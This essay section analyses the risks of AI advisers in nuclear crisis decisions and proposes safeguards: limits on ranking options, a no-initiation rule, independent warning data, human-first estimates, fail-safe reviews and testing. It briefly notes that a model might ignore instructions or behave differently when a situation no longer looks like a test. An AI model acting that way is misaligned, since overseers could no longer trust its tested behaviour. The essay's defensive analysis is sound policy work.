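Even if automation works as a threat, it could easily do more harm than good. Suppose a state gains 5 from winning a dispute and loses 100 in a nuclear war. If automation makes the enemy 9 percentage points more likely to back down, it is worth 0.45 to the state. A rise of 0.45 percentage points in the chance of accidental war would cancel that benefit. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend such systems, but they worry that leaders may find them tempting.

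Their experiments concern machines with launch authority, which an AI adviser lacks, but they show why states might break or avoid pledges of human control. A leader who wants to look dangerous may even benefit from claiming that humans have less control than they do.

### Could AI correct human errors?

It is easier to argue for an AI adviser than for automated launch. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the optimists' view that AI could process more warning data than people can under pressure, reducing both false alarms and missed attacks. An AI adviser could also question a president who wanted to strike for bad reasons, as a human adviser would, but with no career at risk.

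Whether this reduces the danger depends on how the president uses the advice. Suppose that after a false alarm, she would wrongly favour launching 5 per cent of the time and the adviser would wrongly recommend it 10 per cent of the time. In a real attack, each would wrongly favour holding 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, four ways of combining their judgements give these results:

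| How the president decides | Launch on a false alarm | No launch in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only her own judgement | 5% | 10% |
| Always follows the adviser | 10% | 10% |
| Launches if either favours it | 14.5% | 1% |
| Launches only if both favour it | 0.5% | 19% |

The adviser is worse than the president at recognising false alarms, but requiring both to agree before she launches can still reduce wrongful launches by a factor of ten. It also makes her more likely to hold back during a real attack. If the losses are again 100 for a false launch and 20 for failing to launch, and the alarm is equally likely to be real or false, requiring agreement lowers the expected loss from 3.5 to 2.15. Always following the adviser raises it to 6.

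Human control protects against bad advice mainly when the president's errors are independent of the adviser's. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, they may be wrong at once, as every display was in 1979. Automation bias also weakens independence, because a president who has seen the machine's answer may no longer form her own. VRYAN had the opposite problem, since its errors came from its users.

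Researchers could measure much of this in an experiment that gives officials a simulated nuclear crisis and AI advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. Some officials would record their own judgement before seeing the advice, and others afterwards. Researchers could then compare how often each group rejected bad advice and how often it rejected good advice.

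## Which safeguards can be built into the adviser and its use?

The most drastic safeguard is to keep AI out of ranking nuclear options. Chaudhry and Klein (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a policy paper for the Future of Life Institute, want the United States to prohibit or very strictly limit AI in the riskiest areas of military decision-making. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also treats limits on where, when and how AI enters a decision as a higher priority than human oversight. It argues that oversight stops working once people treat the machine's suggestion as final.

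Banning AI from ranking options would deal with bad utility functions, bad probabilities and unstable answers, but ranking is hard to define. A program that picks four of thirty stored options for the president's screen has in effect ranked those four above the other 26, even if it lists them alphabetically. A staff officer might also ask a chatbot which option is best and pass on the answer as his own. The ban would therefore need to cover selecting options as well as ordering them, and staff would have to declare any use of AI in preparing their advice. AI would still be used in earlier steps such as intelligence analysis.

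### Evidence without a recommendation

A milder rule would let the software report evidence and consequences but not name a best option. Agahi describes two suitable tasks: comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and looking for odd patterns that suggest a faulty sensor. For each option, the software could also estimate the deaths at home and abroad, the weapons lost and the time left to change course.

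If the adviser doesn't rank the options, the president has to weigh the consequences herself, which makes automation bias less likely and keeps the designer's values out of the final step. Her staff should also be able to trace each figure to its source. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that a system's design, not just its operators' caution, has to protect human authority. People should be able to reject an output without stopping the work, and to see which model, data and rules produced it.

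But a selection of facts can amount to a recommendation. A report favours a strike if its first line gives the number of missiles that would be lost by waiting and foreign deaths don't appear until the fourth page. Giving only a figure such as "94 per cent" has much the same effect. Designers could reduce this problem by agreeing in peacetime to list the same consequences in the same order for every option, though someone would still have to decide which consequences to include.

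### A specimen report

If the adviser does rank options, it can show how the ranking changes with values and probabilities. Suppose that in the shared example, analysts put the chance of enemy attack at 0.10 but consider anything from 0.06 to 0.50 plausible. An adviser that counts only the state's own population and uses the best estimate would print "1. Hold, 2. Strike". A fuller report, with the same invented losses as before, would look like this:

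| What counts | Break-even probability | Estimated chance of attack | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own nuclear forces | 0.05 | 0.06 to 0.50 | Strike, across the whole range |
| Own population | 0.40 | 0.06 to 0.50 | Hold up to 0.40, strike above it |
| Everyone | 0.80 | 0.06 to 0.50 | Hold, across the whole range |

The single ranking does not show how easily the advice could change. If the president counts only her own population, holding ranks first only while the chance of attack is below 0.40. That threshold is well inside the plausible range, so better intelligence could change the advice. If she counts everyone, no probability in that range would change it.

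The table also shows that she doesn't need an exact weight for foreign deaths if she is sure they count for more than a tenth as much as deaths at home. At a tenth, the break-even probability is 0.50, the top of the analysts' range, so at any greater weight hold ranks first throughout that range. If a general urges her to strike when the best estimate is 0.10, she can ask him which losses he has left out or which estimates he disputes.

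These break-even probabilities are less exact than they look. If the harm from a first strike could be between 30 and 60, the break-even probability is no longer 0.40 but a range from 0.30 to 0.60. Leaders might also treat the threshold as a rule and think that an estimate of 0.41 requires a strike. Seeing such tables in peacetime would give them time to question the numbers.

### Options that must always appear

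At the top of that range, under the own-population function, strike has an expected loss of 40 and hold has an expected loss of 50. But in the earlier examples with the same chance of attack, the expected loss was 26 for a week of intelligence work and 25 for an offer to pull back forces. An adviser that always had to list waiting, verification and negotiation would have ranked both of those options above strike.

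This safeguard follows from Fearon's argument and from the value of waiting. When missiles may already be in the air, the options would have to be quicker, such as waiting three minutes for data from another radar or calling the other capital. The adviser's option to call would be usable only if someone answered the line, and Chaudhry and Klein want the United States to improve and expand its crisis hotlines with adversaries.

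A planner could also satisfy the rule by listing negotiation but scoring it too low to be chosen. The adviser should therefore state the conditions under which each alternative would rank above a strike. The offer to pull back forces would rank higher if it brought the chance of attack below 0.35, and diplomats can debate whether it would.

### A rule against recommending initiation

A fixed rule could stop the adviser from ever recommending that the state start a nuclear conflict, however the options score. Like the lexical ban discussed earlier, it protects against a planner who enters an enormous loss for national ruin. A separate program that checks the adviser's output would enforce the rule more dependably than an instruction to a language model, which the model might not follow. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports a similar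 suggestion from civil nuclear experts that rule-based layers or physics models could corroborate an AI's output for high-stakes decisions.

The hard part is defining initiation. A launch on a false alarm starts a war, so a rule that let the adviser recommend "retaliation" based on a warning would fail to prevent one of the adviser's worst possible mistakes. A strict rule would forbid the adviser from recommending any launch until independent sensors had confirmed a nuclear detonation on the state's territory or forces.

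Like the lexical ban, this version is hardest to follow for a state whose weapons are all exposed. If failing to launch in a real attack would lose that state an extra 100, then after the crisis alarm that has a 91 per cent probability of being real, its expected loss is 91 if it holds and 9 if it launches. Its leaders would have a strong reason to ignore the adviser or switch off the rule.

The rule also conflicts with the specimen report, because a row that ranks a strike first comes close to recommending one. A government could use such tables in peacetime to find bad utility functions and vague estimates, but allow only an adviser bound by the rule in a crisis.

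### Threats of first use

Some alliances rely on a threat to use nuclear weapons first. NATO did so during the Cold War to deter a conventional Soviet invasion. Allies who still depend on such a threat might fear that a no-initiation rule would weaken it.

Chaudhry and Klein want the United States to give up the threat of first use by declaring that it will never start a nuclear conflict, which they think would ease tensions and make it easier to recognise fake intelligence about American actions. A rule that only stops the AI adviser from recommending first use would be a much smaller change, because the president could still order it, planners could still prepare for it and human advisers could still recommend it. NATO's threat of first use has also never depended on software that would endorse it.

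The objection is stronger if leaders come to depend on the adviser, or if an enemy takes a public rule as a sign of reluctance. Suppose a conventional war against an ally does 20 units of harm and a nuclear war does 100. The rule is then worth having if it prevents more than one nuclear war for every five conventional wars it leads to. If one in ten of those conventional wars turned nuclear, each would do 30 units of harm on average, and the rule would have to prevent more than three nuclear wars for every ten conventional ones. Nobody can measure either effect, but critics of the rule would have to argue that the conventional wars it leads to far outnumber the nuclear wars it prevents.

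Advice on retaliation differs because a nuclear war has already begun. Peters imagines that China has used a nuclear weapon first and the president has ordered a nuclear response. A commander then asks a model which strike would be most likely to end the war and which would be most likely to provoke a full-scale nuclear attack. The rule would allow the model to answer, so it would not weaken the threat to retaliate. But the forecasts would be as hard to check as any others, and the model should be able to recommend a non-nuclear response if the president has not yet decided. One warhead on a military base shouldn't justify recommending the destruction of cities, so the rule could still forbid the adviser to recommend a higher level of nuclear war.

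Peters would also consult the model when the United States was considering using nuclear weapons first, for example to end a war on favourable terms. Under the rule, the model could forecast how China would respond to such a strike but could not recommend one.

### Separating the warning from the advice

*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative based on interviews with 32 experts. It raises the concern that new technology can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that decision-makers should never rely solely on AI for information and should always be able to check its conclusions against independent sources.

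The president could receive the warning data by a route that the advisory model can't alter. The model would receive the probability of attack from the warning staff and would not be allowed to revise it, which guards against counting evidence twice. Suppose political tension has already led the warning staff to raise the prior probability of an attack tenfold, to 1 in 1,000 a day, so that an alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real. If the advisory model multiplies the odds by ten again because of the same tension, it will report 91 per cent, which is above the launch threshold of 83 per cent in the earlier example, even though there is no new evidence.

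Separation doesn't help if both routes start from the same faulty sensor, if the president's staff let the model's account of enemy intentions influence how they read the radar, or if nobody looks at the independent evidence. Agahi warns against relying on AI assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them. Her example, from conventional war, is the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed more than 150 people.

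### Recording a human judgement first

If an officer has to write down her own estimate before she sees the machine's, she can't copy it. This protects the independence that makes a second opinion useful. A record of both estimates would also show later how often officers changed their minds and whether they were right to.

The record could also show too little trust. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise in which players had more confidence in human sources of decision support than in machine sources. An officer with that attitude might reject a correct warning.

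The procedure works only if the officer is competent without the machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* calls for a reviewer who knows the field and is trained in the pitfalls of the role. Shaw and colleagues warn that people who overuse AI can lose their skills, so officers would need regular practice without it.

When the two estimates differ, someone has to resolve the disagreement. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes automatically sending ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level of review. That suits a warning centre, but a president with twelve minutes to decide has nobody above her and may not have time to write anything down. She could instead hear from her human advisers before seeing the machine's assessment.

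### Fail-safe reviews

Safeguards can weaken as software, staff and threats change. A fail-safe review is a periodic, comprehensive and independent examination of a state's nuclear systems, intended to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Former senator Sam Nunn, who co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposed in March 2020 that nuclear-armed states conduct such reviews (European Leadership Network, *Global nuclear fail-safe meeting summaries and related documents*). The term "fail-safe" is much older. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) cites a 1958 memorandum about launching American bombers that would continue to their targets only if they received a specific instruction.

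Only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. The diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick chaired the first, from 1990 to 1992. Berghofer finds evidence that it led to at least one change, the coded control devices that the navy added to its Trident submarine missiles in the late 1990s. Congress ordered another review in December 2021. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that this review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, whereas Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that no briefing had taken place. NTI gives no date for the briefing, so it may have taken place after Berghofer wrote.

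NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* recommends an independent panel with access to classified material and input from government, science and industry. The president would set the direction and Congress would oversee the results. The American review's remit included warning systems and mistaken launches caused by false warnings, so an AI adviser would fit within it.

Traditional fail-safe measures such as coded locks would not stop a president acting on bad advice, because her order would be authorised. Reviewers of an AI adviser would have to ask who chose its utility function, what it recommends by default and which earlier assessments already contain AI. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may invalidate assumptions behind past reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

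A government would also need to repeat the review whenever the model, its data or its instructions changed. About thirty years passed between the two American reviews, but a government could replace an AI model within months. A state can do all this without negotiating with anyone, which is an advantage over arms control.

### Testing before use

In *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a former chief AI officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery argues that officials should use statistical tests to approve models for specific uses, and should not declare any model safe for government in general. Chaudhry and Klein want AI systems to undergo audits, stress tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) before the military buys them.

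*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* provides much of the method for testing an adviser, including repeating questions, shuffling the options, varying the countries and framings, and allowing answers outside the listed options. Testers should also report refusals and test the system as officials will use it, since added instructions, documents and tools may change its behaviour. Each subject needs its own test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. An adviser meant to take negotiation seriously should have to pass tests on both escalation and arms control.

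Jensen and colleagues don't say what level of consistency is acceptable. A government would have to choose one, preferably before seeing any results. It might, for example, reject an adviser that does any of the following:

- recommends starting a nuclear conflict in even one run
- gives nuclear answers in some runs and non-nuclear answers in others on more than 1 per cent of prompts
- changes its recommendation on more than 1 per cent of prompts when only the order of the options or harmless wording changes
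- recommends escalation more often than a panel of experienced officials given the same scenarios

These limits are invented, but they would be demanding. All eight models in the benchmark would fail the limit on mixed answers, because even the most consistent model gave mixed answers on 13 per cent of prompts. The human panel would have to be large, since experts can disagree sharply. Agreeing with officials wouldn't prove the adviser right. A program that always recommended holding would pass all these tests, so testers should also check whether it recognises strong evidence of an attack.

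A clean test record is weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests. If an adviser makes no forbidden recommendation in 3,000 independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on such tests is below 1 in 1,000. But if the 3,000 runs come from only 60 basic scenarios, and the adviser's failures depend on the kind of crisis, the clean record shows only that the kinds that cause failures make up less than about 5 per cent of the crises the scenarios represent.

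A real crisis might not resemble any of the tests. The enemy might feed the system false data, a frightened leader might keep asking until she got the answer she wanted, or the model might behave differently because the situation no longer looked like a test. Testing can reveal good reasons to reject an adviser, but it can't establish that the adviser would be safe in a nuclear crisis.

### Would leaders get worse advice?

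A leader who doesn't get a ranking from a machine will get one from people, whose careers, rivalries and favourite plans can bias it. Suppose that human staff would wrongly rank a strike first in 5 crises out of 100, and an AI adviser would do so in 2. Relying on the staff alone would then mean three more wrong recommendations to strike per hundred crises. This is Peters' argument for using better predictions, applied to rankings.

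But nobody knows either rate. Evidence that a model forecasts well would also support using its forecasts, which most of these safeguards allow. They don't let software take the last step of combining the forecasts with somebody's values. The president can do that herself when there are three or four options, but she will need help with thirty, and it would be reasonable to let the software rank the non-nuclear ones.

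Software could also improve human advice by criticising it. If the staff recommended a strike, the program would check for evidence counted twice, deaths left out and alternatives nobody had considered, but it could never propose a strike itself. It would have to present the strongest objections it could find every time, because a leader might otherwise take the absence of objections for approval. Its objections might sometimes dissuade a leader from launching during a real attack, but for a state with secure submarines that mistake is much less harmful than launching on a false alarm.
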